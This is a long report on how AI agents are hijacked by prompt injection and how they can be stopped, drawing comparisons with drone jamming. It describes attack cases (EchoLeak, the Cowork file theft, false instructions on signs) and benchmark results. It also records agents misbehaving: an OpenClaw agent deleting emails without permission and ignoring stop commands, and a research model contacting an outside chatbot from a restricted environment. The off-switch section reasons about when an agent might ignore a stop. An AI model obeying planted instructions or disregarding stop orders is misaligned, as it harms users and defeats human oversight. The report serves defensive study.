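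Commanders also work hard to keep their links. Ukraine's security service says one man registered more than 1,000 Starlink terminals for Russia, which suggests that the Russian army was not content to let its drones choose targets. When Starshield slowed down in October 2026, Ukrainian troops cancelled missions. The cancellations are only moderate evidence that they wanted a human in charge, because many of those drones may have had no autonomous mode. A live link also lets a commander see whether a strike worked, switch to a better target, or call a drone back before it drifts into an allied country.

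A drone can obey its pilot while the link works and continue autonomously when it fails. This is usually better for the attacking army than relying on a pilot or software alone, so jamming gives armies more reason to add an autonomous fallback than to remove the link. The pilot then loses control on flights where the enemy is actively interfering and keeps it on the easier ones.

By jamming a radio-steered Shahed over Kyiv, Ukraine may save the pilot's intended target but put another building at risk. Jamming is probably still worth it if the pilot was about to hit a power station that heats half the city. Checking this would require figures comparing the harm done by drones with and without their radio links, which nobody has published.

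Keeping the link doesn't guarantee much control either. Molfar cites a 2025 study by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on systems that propose targets for a person to approve. An operator may trust the software's suggestion over their own judgement, and faster suggestions leave less time to check each one. Research by the UN's disarmament institute, also cited by Molfar, found that human control depends on far more than a cancel button, including training, the interface and the time available. Someone approving a target every few seconds may therefore have very little control, even over a perfect link, compared with a pilot steering one drone by cable.

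### What the rules require

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, calls for designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot or keep a live link to the weapon. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get an operator's input before continuing.

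Under the first edition of the directive, from 2012, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle that lost communications was not to choose and attack targets that an authorised person hadn't already selected. That would have ruled out the fallback Beskrestnov describes, at least for this class of weapon. The same edition listed jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure and required designers to guard against losing control to unauthorised parties, which covers forged orders in general terms.

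The lost-link rule in the Pentagon's 2012 directive had a large gap, because it applied only to semi-autonomous weapons and the directive allowed fully autonomous ones under a separate approval process. The 2012 wording shows that a government can write such a rule, but the Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 and may have amended it since, so that wording may not bind American programmes in 2026.

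In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wanted limits on targets, duration and area, along with human supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation". That recommendation doesn't cover what should happen when an enemy has cut or forged the link to the weapon. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a legally binding agreement should contain.

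Governments have discussed such an agreement for years in a UN expert group. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. A drone that locks on to an object its pilot chose appears to fall outside that definition because a person made the selection, even though nobody can stop the drone once the link fails.

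For the weapons it covers, the draft lists measures that states "should" take to keep human judgement and control. One is to make sure that a weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The draft doesn't mention links that an enemy has cut, jammed or forged. Because of the "and/or", a state could satisfy the measure with only a remote off switch, which an enemy could disable with a jammer, or with only a timer, which would keep working under jamming but would give no human a chance to step in.

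Other measures in the draft limit how long an operation lasts and confine the weapon to a defined perimeter. These could partly replace live control, but the time limit is more robust. A weapon needs accurate position data to stay inside a perimeter, so spoofing could take it across the boundary while its software computed that it was still inside. A timer with its own clock is much harder to tamper with from outside, but it still leaves room for harm, since a drone flying at 180 km/h covers 30 km in ten minutes.

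The group revised the draft during 2026. In the transcript of the September session, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair summarizes the main changes without singling out deactivation and calls several changes to the control measures stylistic. The deactivation measure therefore probably survived in some form, although delegates were still due to discuss the paragraphs on the role of humans informally that evening. The chair later told a United Nations meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

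States agreed on less than the word "consensus" suggests. France stressed during the session that the text was not a treaty. Türkiye said for the record that it should not be read as requiring constant direct human control, according to another United Nations transcript. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the legal blog EJIL: Talk!, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?". In November, opposition from the United States and Russia kept a UN arms conference from agreeing on a mandate for a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

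If a future treaty simply required an off switch, an enemy who could imitate the "deactivate" command could stop a whole attack. Every army therefore has a military reason to make the command hard to trigger or to leave it out. Strict authentication would help, but jamming could still block the genuine command.

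## Tests and incidents in which AI agents obeyed false instructions

Suppose the power company with the inspection drone also runs an AI agent that reads contractors' emails, looks up customer records and books repairs. A stranger emails the agent a passage written to look like an order, and the agent carries it out. The stranger hasn't jammed a signal, broken encryption or logged in to the company's systems. This attack is called prompt injection. The attacker places text or images in what an AI model reads so that the model treats them as instructions.

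OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its models, distinguishes two kinds of prompt injection. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's higher-priority instructions. In an indirect injection, the malicious instructions are in material from a third party, such as a web page or an email. The indirect kind is closer to the attacks on drones, because the agent's user has done nothing wrong. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also calls it agent hijacking.

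### A false reading that is also a false order

A drone gets its position and its orders through separate equipment, so coordinates from the satellite receiver cannot make the autopilot obey a new pilot.

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email in one long sequence of text, sometimes with images. Markers show where each part begins, and the model has learned in training to treat the parts differently. But nothing in its construction prevents it from following an instruction in the wrong part, such as the email.

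Prompt injection therefore resembles both spoofing and command takeover. It enters through the channel the agent uses to observe its surroundings, as a false satellite signal does, and the agent then obeys someone who isn't its operator. The authentication that protects a command link is little help here, because the email is genuine and the company's mail system can prove who sent it. The agent fails by taking orders from someone who is only allowed to send it messages.

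A stranger can also give an agent false facts. If an email gives the wrong bank account for a real contractor, the agent may pay a thief while following its user's instructions exactly. This resembles spoofing a drone's position more closely than a planted order does. An agent that ignored every planted order could still make that payment, so a good score on a prompt injection test is no evidence that an agent can recognise false facts.

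### Where the comparison with radio breaks down

In radio spoofing, the false signal has to reach the receiver and displace the real one, which is why Russia and Ukraine keep adding antenna elements and transmitters. With planted text, the AI model receives both the false instruction and the user's request intact, and the outcome depends on which one it acts on.

The attacker may not need any access to the agent either. Someone can publish a web page with false instructions without knowing which agents will read it. The false signals from Kaliningrad are just as indiscriminate, but they reach a few hundred kilometres at most, while a web page has no such limit and costs almost nothing to keep online.

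An AI agent has one advantage over a satellite receiver in that it can judge meaning, while the receiver can only check whether its signals agree with one another. The agent can recognise, for example, that a restaurant review shouldn't contain orders about the user's files. Attackers know this, so they try to make the planted order look like a reasonable part of the task.

An agent has to judge which instructions to follow because many of those it reads are legitimate. A user may ask it to follow the set-up steps in a manual, or to do whatever a manager's email asks. An agent that refused all instructions from documents would be safe from indirect injection but unable to do these tasks.

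### Early tests and what better attackers did to them

CAISI published one of the first government evaluations in January 2025. It used AgentDojo, a public test in which an agent works in simulated settings such as email and banking. The agent gets an ordinary task, and the data it reads while working contains planted instructions. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted task. CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in the test and extending it, and developed new attacks with the UK's AI Security Institute.

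The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the strongest new one. Both results came from the same model, so the lower figure reflects the weakness of the old attacks as much as the agent's resistance to them.

Public competitions draw on attack ideas from many people rather than one team. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an early one, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time on average, and direct ones 5.7 per cent. When the organisers retried a selected set of the attacks, most models failed nearly every time within ten tries. Those models are now old, so the rates are out of date, but indirect attacks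 have continued to succeed more often than direct ones in later tests.

### The 2026 competition

A newer competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, was limited to indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios involved agents that called software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Competitors succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2 per cent.

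None of the models resisted every attack. The share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.5 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results compare developers better than the companies' own tests do, because all the models were tested in the same competition. The developers have since replaced these models, which is why Gray Swan plans to repeat the exercise every quarter.

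Competitors had to make the agent take a harmful action without the user noticing. This combines a forged order with the false-picture failure, since the user could have stopped the agent but had no sign that anything was wrong. Passengers on the *White Rose of Drachs* could feel the yacht turn, but someone who sees only an agent's final reply has no such cue.

He and Zharmagambetov also released 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, a Chinese family of models, but not on any of the closed models. The organisers may well have released these 95 because they were safe to publish, which would make them a poor sample for judging how often attacks carry over from one model to another. In the 2025 competition, attacks carried over to Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, neither of which had taken part.

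### What the developers reported in late 2026

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, are much better than those for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tests its models internally with GPT-Red, an AI model it trained to attack other models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, Sol obeyed the planted instructions in 3.77 per cent of indirect attacks and failed in about 0.05 per cent of direct ones. Astra failed in 0.21 per cent of indirect attacks and 0.01 per cent of direct ones.

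OpenAI also had Gray Swan test Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions. Within 15 attempts, an attacker would succeed in an estimated 8.5 per cent of scenarios with Astra, against 27.0 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. This threefold improvement is good, but much smaller than an eighteenfold one.

The most likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI used GPT-Red to train Astra as well as to test it. A model trained against one attacker should do especially well against that attacker. Gray Swan's attacks came from people outside OpenAI, so the smaller improvement is probably the better guide to how Astra would do against an unfamiliar attacker. Even that may overstate its performance, because the attacks dated from the first months of 2026 and nobody had written them to target Astra. Astra also had its safeguards switched on in the Gray Swan test.

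Choosing a different model from the same family can undo much of the gain. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a failure rate of 2.87 per cent for GPT-6 Sol on OpenAI's indirect test, nearly 14 times Astra's rate and not much better than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A company building an agent on GPT-6 Sol therefore shouldn't rely on Astra's headline figure.

OpenAI ran another test with an agent that had a browsing task but no internet connection. The agent could reach only a simulated message board, where the testers had left instructions to misbehave. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52 per cent of runs. Astra engaged with the board in 27 per cent of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so 52 per cent isn't an estimate of how often Sol would do this in ordinary use. Astra's result is encouraging,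 but it comes from one artificial setting.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published the same month, gives no single headline number for its results. Opus 5.5 did about as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, or better on every injection test in the card. Anthropic made that comparison without the extra safeguards it applies in its products, so a customer's agent should be somewhat harder to hijack than the bare model. Both companies have since published newer cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's next card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* on 11 November.

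Google has disclosed less. VentureBeat, a technology news site, found that the launch material for Gemini 3 described stronger resistance to prompt injection but gave no figure. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four areas of severe risk, including cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, but prompt injection is not one of them. Customers choosing between Gemini 3 and a rival therefore had less information, though the missing figure isn't evidence that the model is weak.

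### One attempt or two hundred

An attacker who fails can usually try again, and each new email costs almost nothing. A rate for single attempts therefore understates the danger from someone persistent. If every attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

VentureBeat reported figures from February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen without safeguards. A single attempt to make the model obey false instructions succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, ten would produce at least one success 86 per cent of the time, and 200 would almost always do so. The actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent, so the attempts were far from independent.

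The attempts were evidently not independent. Some combinations of task and attack probably fail however often the attacker repeats them, while others succeed early. The formula therefore overstates the danger, though by less than the single-attempt figure understates it. In CAISI's evaluation, the average success rate also rose, from 57 to 80 per cent, when it tried each attack 25 times.

A similar problem arises when one attacker reaches many agents at once. At Astra's rate of 0.21 per cent, a web page that 10,000 agents read would hijack about 21 of them on average. But if the agents are copies of the same model doing similar work, a given page may hijack almost none of them or most of them. Drones that run the same software also share the same weaknesses. The problem is worse for AI agents because an attacker can privately test wording on a copy of the model before publishing it.

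### Why the numbers don't line up

The published rates differ by a factor of several hundred, and the quality of the models explains only part of that.

| Agent | Attacks | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | Single attempts | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | Selected from competitions | Scenarios that fail within 15 attempts | 8.5% |
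| Claude Opus 4.5 | People in a competition | Single attempts | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | Anthropic's test | Single attempts | 17.8% |
| The same | The same | Success within 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| The same, with safeguards | The same | Success within 200 attempts | 57.1% |

The two tests in the table used different attacks and different tasks. That is a much better explanation for the roughly 35-fold rise in the hijacking rate between Claude 4.5 and 4.6 than a drop in the model's resistance. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so the kind of work matters at least as much as the model.

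Results also depend on whether the attacker adapts. VentureBeat contrasts a robustness score of 0.963 in one developer's system card, based on known attacks on one kind of task, with an attack success rate of 31.5 per cent in one of Anthropic's, based on 129 browser environments where the attacker adjusted to the model's behaviour. Testing against a stronger attacker produces a worse number, so customers who simply choose the lowest attack success rate favour companies that test less rigorously.

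OpenAI's internal rates for its own models don't predict their Gray Swan results either. If attempts were independent, the internal rates would imply that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 44 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 3 per cent against Astra. The Gray Swan figures are 27.0 and 8.5 per cent, so the internal rates seem to overstate Sol's vulnerability and understate Astra's.

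It can be unclear what a success rate counts. The paper on the 2025 competition reports 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, which is 3.4 per cent, but it gives the overall success rate as 12.7 per cent. Presumably one rate is based on whole conversations and the other on single messages. None of these figures is the chance that a particular company will suffer a breach, as TechRepublic points out about OpenAI's results. That chance also depends on how often people attack the agent and what it can do.

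### Two deployed products

In 2025 the security company Aim Labs disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a worker's emails and files to answer questions. An outsider could send the worker an email with planted instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email along with confidential material, it could pass some of the material to the outsider. As Cross notes, the victim didn't have to do anything, not even click a link or open the email.

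EchoLeak worked because Copilot could follow instructions in messages from strangers, read private files and produce output that reached an outside server. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before the disclosure, so customers had nothing to install. EchoLeak proved that a widely used product was open to this attack, but there is no known victim, and Microsoft said that no customer had been affected.

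Another security company, PromptArmor, demonstrated a similar theft against Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, soon after its launch in January 2026. A document with hidden instructions led the agent to send a user's files to an attacker's account. Anthropic had restricted which outside services the agent could contact, but the restriction allowed connections to Anthropic itself, where the attacker had an account. Russia's Starlink terminals got past Ukraine's whitelist in much the same way. A fix has to check who holds the account as well as which company runs the service.

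### Robots that take orders from signs

The camera experiments showed that stickers on a stop sign can keep a car's software from recognising it. A robot that runs on a model able to read may also follow the words on a sign as an instruction.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed signs bearing false instructions in view of several AI systems. The attacks succeeded up to 95.5 per cent of the time against software that tracks objects from the air, 81.8 per cent against a driving system and 68.1 per cent against a drone choosing where to make an emergency landing. They succeeded more than 87 per cent of the time against a small robotic car in a real building.

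These rates are high, but they may not hold for commercial vehicles. Attacks on ordinary road signs that had worked against academic software mostly failed on the commercial cars that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested. Burbano and colleagues used research systems and a small test vehicle, whereas a commercial driverless taxi has other sensors, a stored map and separate software for braking, and may not let a language model steer at all. Their result does show that this kind of design is vulnerable, and that the attack can still work with printed signs under different lighting and camera angles.

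A vehicle can't solve the problem by ignoring all text around it, because some of that text is a real order. "Stop" on a red octagon is a command from the road authority, and a handwritten "road closed" board after a flood may be just as valid. Road signs can be authenticated only by their appearance and position. Human drivers judge what a sign could plausibly require, and they are occasionally fooled too.

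### Training a model to rank its sources

The most common defence is to train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above anything it reads in a document or web page. As part of this training, OpenAI rewards GPT-Red for finding attacks that work, while the model it attacks learns to resist them. The fall from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent is the best result of this kind so far.

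Training an agent to ignore planted instructions adds no extra steps when the agent is working, but it may also make the agent ignore legitimate instructions or refuse harmless requests. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) reports that training Gemini 2.5 on realistic attacks made it much better at ignoring planted instructions without significantly affecting its ordinary work. OpenAI says it also trains for both goals. Neither statement includes a measurement of how often the models wrongly ignore instructions in a document when the user wanted them followed.

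The larger problem is that training makes agents less likely to obey false instructions but doesn't guarantee that they won't. Google DeepMind found that simpler defences did well against fixed attacks but much worse once the attacker adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. Most of these had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Trained models have improved since then, but anyone evaluating a new defence should still ask who tried to break it and how long they had.

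### Keeping the planner away from the data

Another approach separates the agent's inputs, somewhat like the drone's separate receivers. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the untrusted emails or web pages, but it can't use any tools and only fills in blanks, such as a date or a name. Ordinary software then carries out the plan.

If a user asks an agent to book a repair that a contractor has proposed by email, the planning model decides in advance that the agent will look up the email, extract a date and create a calendar entry. A planted order in the email to send customer records somewhere may well deceive the second model, but that model can't send anything or add a step to the plan, so the worst it can do is return a false date.

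In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe CaMeL, a system they built that tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against a policy before using it. For example, this prevents a confidential file from being sent to an address taken from a stranger's email. The protection is part of the system's structure, so it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

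In the researchers' tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and it read and wrote nearly three times as much text. Completing seven fewer tasks in every hundred seems reasonable for an agent that handles payments, but would be harder to justify for one that summarises the news.

The 77 per cent figure may also overstate how well the approach works, because AgentDojo's tasks are short. Some work, such as finding out why a program is crashing and fixing it, can't be planned without reading the data. Each step depends on what the agent finds, so the planner has to see some of the untrusted material or keep asking the user. Someone also has to write the policies, which must be strict enough for the guarantee to cover more than a little, but not so strict that users face constant requests for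 permission.

### Limiting what the agent may do

The remaining defence is to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The programmer Simon Willison has argued that data theft requires three things together: access to private information, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. EchoLeak involved all three. Removing any one prevents that kind of theft even if the model obeys every planted instruction, but an agent with the other two may still delete files or book the wrong repair.

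The drawback is that people want agents with all three abilities. An assistant that answers email needs to read messages from strangers, look things up in the user's files and send replies. Google therefore uses several layers of protection in its Workspace office software and keeps searching for new attacks, instead of relying on any one restriction.

A compromise is to let the agent act but make it ask before doing anything important. OpenAI measured the effect in simulated offices, where confusing permissions and ambiguous requests gave agents many chances to act without authorisation. With a policy that told the model when to get approval, the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. These weren't mainly tests of planted instructions, so they are only indirect evidence about injection.

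The policy was less effective against data leaks. Sol's leak rate fell from 14.1 to 8.8 per cent, while Astra's barely changed, going from 4.3 to 4.5 per cent. A payment is an obvious point to stop and ask, but a leak can happen through an ordinary-looking message or search, and an agent won't ask about a step it doesn't recognise as risky.

In that test the model determined when the policy applied, so an injection that fooled the model could also prevent the pause for the user's approval. Software outside the model can enforce the pause more reliably, for example by refusing every payment until the user has pressed a button. The button then becomes an override channel with the usual weaknesses. A user who approves 50 harmless requests a day may press it without reading the next one. The request also has to show what the agent will do. If it shows only the agent's summary, planted text could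 distort that summary and mislead the user about what they are approving.

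## Stopping an AI agent: theory, published rules and recorded failures

An approval button stops an AI agent before it acts, but people also need a way to stop one halfway through a task, when it may already be sending emails or moving money. Unlike a lift with an emergency stop, an agent may be able to read a stop order and decide whether to follow it, so its designers have to consider what reason it has to obey.

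### The off-switch game

An agent built only to finish a task has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't finish the task once it is switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for a design without that incentive. They write that earlier work had at best made a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

Their model has one human, one robot and one proposed action. The robot can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either presses the off switch or lets it go ahead. The robot's goal is whatever is best for the human, but it doesn't know exactly what that is.

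Suppose the action is deleting old files from a company's server. It is worth +10 to the company if nobody needs the files and −20 if somebody does, and the robot considers the two equally likely. Acting at once is worth −5 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows whether the files are needed will allow the deletion if they aren't and stop it if they are. Waiting is therefore the best choice, worth +5, the average of +10 and 0.

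The general result, with U for the action's value to the human and E for an average over what the robot believes, is:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the average result when the human chooses between acting and stopping after learning U. The right side is the best average result the robot can get by choosing beforehand. Waiting can't be worse, because the robot gets information from the human's decision without giving anything up. This holds even if the robot is almost sure that the action is good.

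The argument depends on the human's reasons for pressing the switch. If the human presses it at random half the time, waiting is worth −2.5 in the example, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random shutdown to a lightning strike, from which the robot learns nothing about whether its plan was good. A stop order forged by a stranger is equally uninformative, so the robot has no reason under the theorem to obey it.

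### Lost and forged orders in the game

The game has no adversary, but it is easy to add one. Suppose jamming or a software fault blocks the human's stop order with probability q. The robot treats silence as consent, so it then deletes files that somebody needs. The files are needed half the time, and deleting them in that case loses 20, so the value of waiting falls to 5 − 10q. This is zero at q = 0.5, and if stop orders are lost more often than that, the robot does better to switch itself off.

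Losing stop orders never makes it better for the robot to bypass the human, because even if every order is lost, waiting has the same result as acting at once. Forged stop orders, however, can make bypassing the human better. If the two values are changed to +20 and −10, acting at once is worth 5 and waiting is worth 10. If an adversary then forges a stop order for a fraction f of the good actions, waiting is worth 10 − 10f. Above f = 0.5, the robot does better for its owner by ignoring the switch. An adversary who can send enough false stops may therefore do more lasting damage than one who can only block real ones, because false stops weaken the reason for leaving the switch connected.

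A designer can also make the robot treat silence as a refusal, so that it acts only after receiving a "go ahead". Lost messages then prevent useful work instead of letting harmful work through. In the original example, waiting is then worth 5(1 − q), which never falls below zero. However, an outage stops everything, and an adversary who wants to cause harm will try to forge approvals. A drone's designer faces much the same choice when deciding whether the drone should land or fly on after losing its link.

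### Objections to the theorem

The theorem assumes that the human knows what the action is worth, sees the robot's real plan and loses nothing by answering. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. They also model an adult who sometimes makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. At one setting of their formula, the human allows 73 per cent of the good deletions and 12 per cent of the bad ones, and waiting is worth about 2.5 instead of 5.

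*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) develops this objection. Whether the agent should defer depends on how confident it is in its own decision and in the human's. An agent may reason better and process data faster than the human, but know less about what the human wants. If agents also get better at working out what people want, the case for deferring gets weaker for the most capable agents, which people have the most reason to want to stop.

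A very confident agent also has little to gain from asking. Suppose the chance that somebody needs the files is 1 per cent. Acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9, so acting at once is better if the delay reduces the value of waiting by more than 0.2. That would be acceptable if the agent's confidence were justified, but the calculation is the same when the agent is wrong. Designers can't solve this by making the agent doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excessive doubt makes an agent less useful, especially when it has many options.

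"The Off-Switch Game" also acknowledges that its model is limited because the human's decision is the only source of information about U. An agent with other sources might do better to disable the switch, learn what it can and then decide for itself.

The theorem also applies only to a machine that maximises its estimate of what is good for the human. Today's AI agents run on language models, which developers train on text and feedback, and nobody has shown that these models make decisions this way. In some experiments, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. The off-switch game is therefore more useful as a design goal than as a prediction about today's agents.

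### How sure should an agent be before it stops?

Suppose an agent receives a stop order and can't tell who sent it. Let p be the chance that the order is genuine, C the cost of stopping for a false order, and L the loss from ignoring a real one. Obeying has an average cost of (1 − p)C, and ignoring the order has an average cost of pL. Obeying is therefore better when:

p > C / (C + L)

These numbers are only illustrative. For an agent drafting a report, the harm from a needless stop (C) might be 1 and the harm from ignoring a genuine order (L) might be 99, so the agent should stop if there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the order is genuine. Stopping is riskier for an agent halfway through moving customer records to a new database, because it could leave both copies incomplete. If C is 40 and L is 60 in that case, the threshold rises to 40 per cent.

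The chance that a stop order is genuine depends partly on how many false ones are sent. The hypothetical railway in the discussion of Poland's radio-stop system had 20 real emergencies and 100 false stops a year, so about 17 per cent of its stop orders were genuine. At that rate, the agent drafting the report should obey an unverified stop order, but the agent moving the database should not.

An adversary can exploit this by sending false orders. With 20 genuine orders a year, just over 30 false ones push p below 40 per cent, after which the database agent should ignore every order it can't verify, including the real ones. Pushing p below 1 per cent takes more than 1,980 false orders. Making stops less disruptive lowers the threshold, so it both limits the damage from each false order and makes it much harder for an adversary to discredit the channel.

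Pausing is often the best way to reduce the harm done by a stop. The database agent could finish copying the current record, hold its position and wait for somebody to confirm the order. If that reduces the harm from 40 to 2 and prevents the same loss, the threshold falls from 40 per cent to about 3 per cent.

The main objection to having an agent judge whether orders are authentic is that this gives it a new reason to disregard real ones. A genuine emergency order may come from an unfamiliar person in a hurry and contradict everything the agent was told before, just as a fake would. Training that rewards finished tasks could push the agent's estimate of p downwards, since an agent that classes a stop order as fake gets to finish. Prompt injection adds a further risk, because an attacker can plant text telling the agent to expect false stop messages.

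It is safer to put both the check and the stop outside the agent. A separate program can verify who sent the order and then cut the agent's access to the model and its tools. The threshold still matters, but the program's designers apply it in advance when they decide how strict the check should be and which orders need one.

### The researcher who had to run to her computer

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to look through her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so, but it started deleting messages anyway.

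Yue sent the OpenClaw agent stop commands from her phone, but it ignored them, and she then ran to the Mac mini it was working on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, in a post that had close to 10 million views by early March, according to Fortune (2026). Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that she published screenshots of the ignored commands and that she had earlier tried the agent on a smaller inbox, where it did well enough that she trusted it.

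The case rests on her account, which is fairly convincing because a safety researcher has little reason to invent a story that makes her look careless. The extent of the damage is less clear. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted emails, and OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry with a machine-written summary, reports "hundreds". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent tried to delete emails.

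Yue thinks the larger inbox triggered compaction, in which an agent's software condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room for more, and that her instruction to ask first was lost in the process. That would explain why the agent began deleting without permission, but not why it continued after her stop commands, which she sent afterwards. Better memory would therefore help only with the first problem. The model may have read the stop commands and continued, or the software may have been working through a batch of deletions without checking for messages.

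Nobody attacked Yue's agent. Her rule and her stop commands failed because they were text that the agent had to read and follow. She stopped it by acting on the computer itself, which didn't depend on the agent. With a button on her phone that ended the program remotely, she wouldn't have had to run to the computer.

### When the outside stop fails

A stop mechanism outside the agent can also fail. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert that an internal research model had contacted an outside chatbot from a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The system should then have shut the run down automatically, but it failed to do so, and staff had to end the run manually two and a half hours later.

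The monitoring worked, and a person knew about the problem almost at once. But acknowledging the alert did not stop the run, and whoever acknowledged it may have assumed that the automatic system was dealing with the problem. On the *Marco Polo*, an officer who heard alarms during a handover similarly assumed that his colleague knew what to do. This mistake would be less likely if the system showed whether the run had stopped as well as whether somebody had seen the alert.

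By early November OpenAI had introduced Control Room, a central stop system for its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as halting a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that monitoring models check what the models in training are doing and send Control Room the identification number of any job that should stop. When that job next requests output from its model, the software running the model checks the job's permission and refuses.

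Stored copies of earlier permissions cause the delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate. The delay is far shorter than two and a half hours, but it starts only when somebody or something decides to stop the job. If detection had taken as long as it did in September, the run would still have lasted about a quarter of an hour.

If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects every request until the service is back. Blocking the stop system therefore stops the models too. An adversary can't keep a model running that way, but could halt OpenAI's research just by bringing down this one system. OpenAI has in effect decided that false stops do little harm compared with missed ones, which seems right for research that can resume the next day. A hospital might decide differently about an agent that manages its oxygen supply.

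Refusing further output also doesn't undo what a model has already done, such as sending an email, and a program the model started may keep running unless something else ends it. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's most advanced research models, and the company is extending it to other research, but it does not cover customers' agents. OpenAI says its public services already have their own ways to withdraw a model and deal with emergencies.

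Anyone who controls a central switch controls everything connected to it. In Ukraine, for example, somebody slowed down the country's Starshield terminals. A company can reduce this risk by letting any one of many people stop a job but requiring several to agree before it restarts.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Outside controls can fail, so developers also train their models to accept being stopped. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, ranks instructions in a "chain of command" that determines which one the model should follow when two conflict. No developer or user can override the rules at the top level.

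The version of the Model Spec that OpenAI released on 29 October 2026 adds an oversight rule at that top level. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should use good judgement where their instructions run out while remaining faithful to human oversight. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the old and new texts, the model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or shut it down, and must obey orders to pause or abandon a task. It may object through proper channels, but it must not hide information or obstruct the correction.

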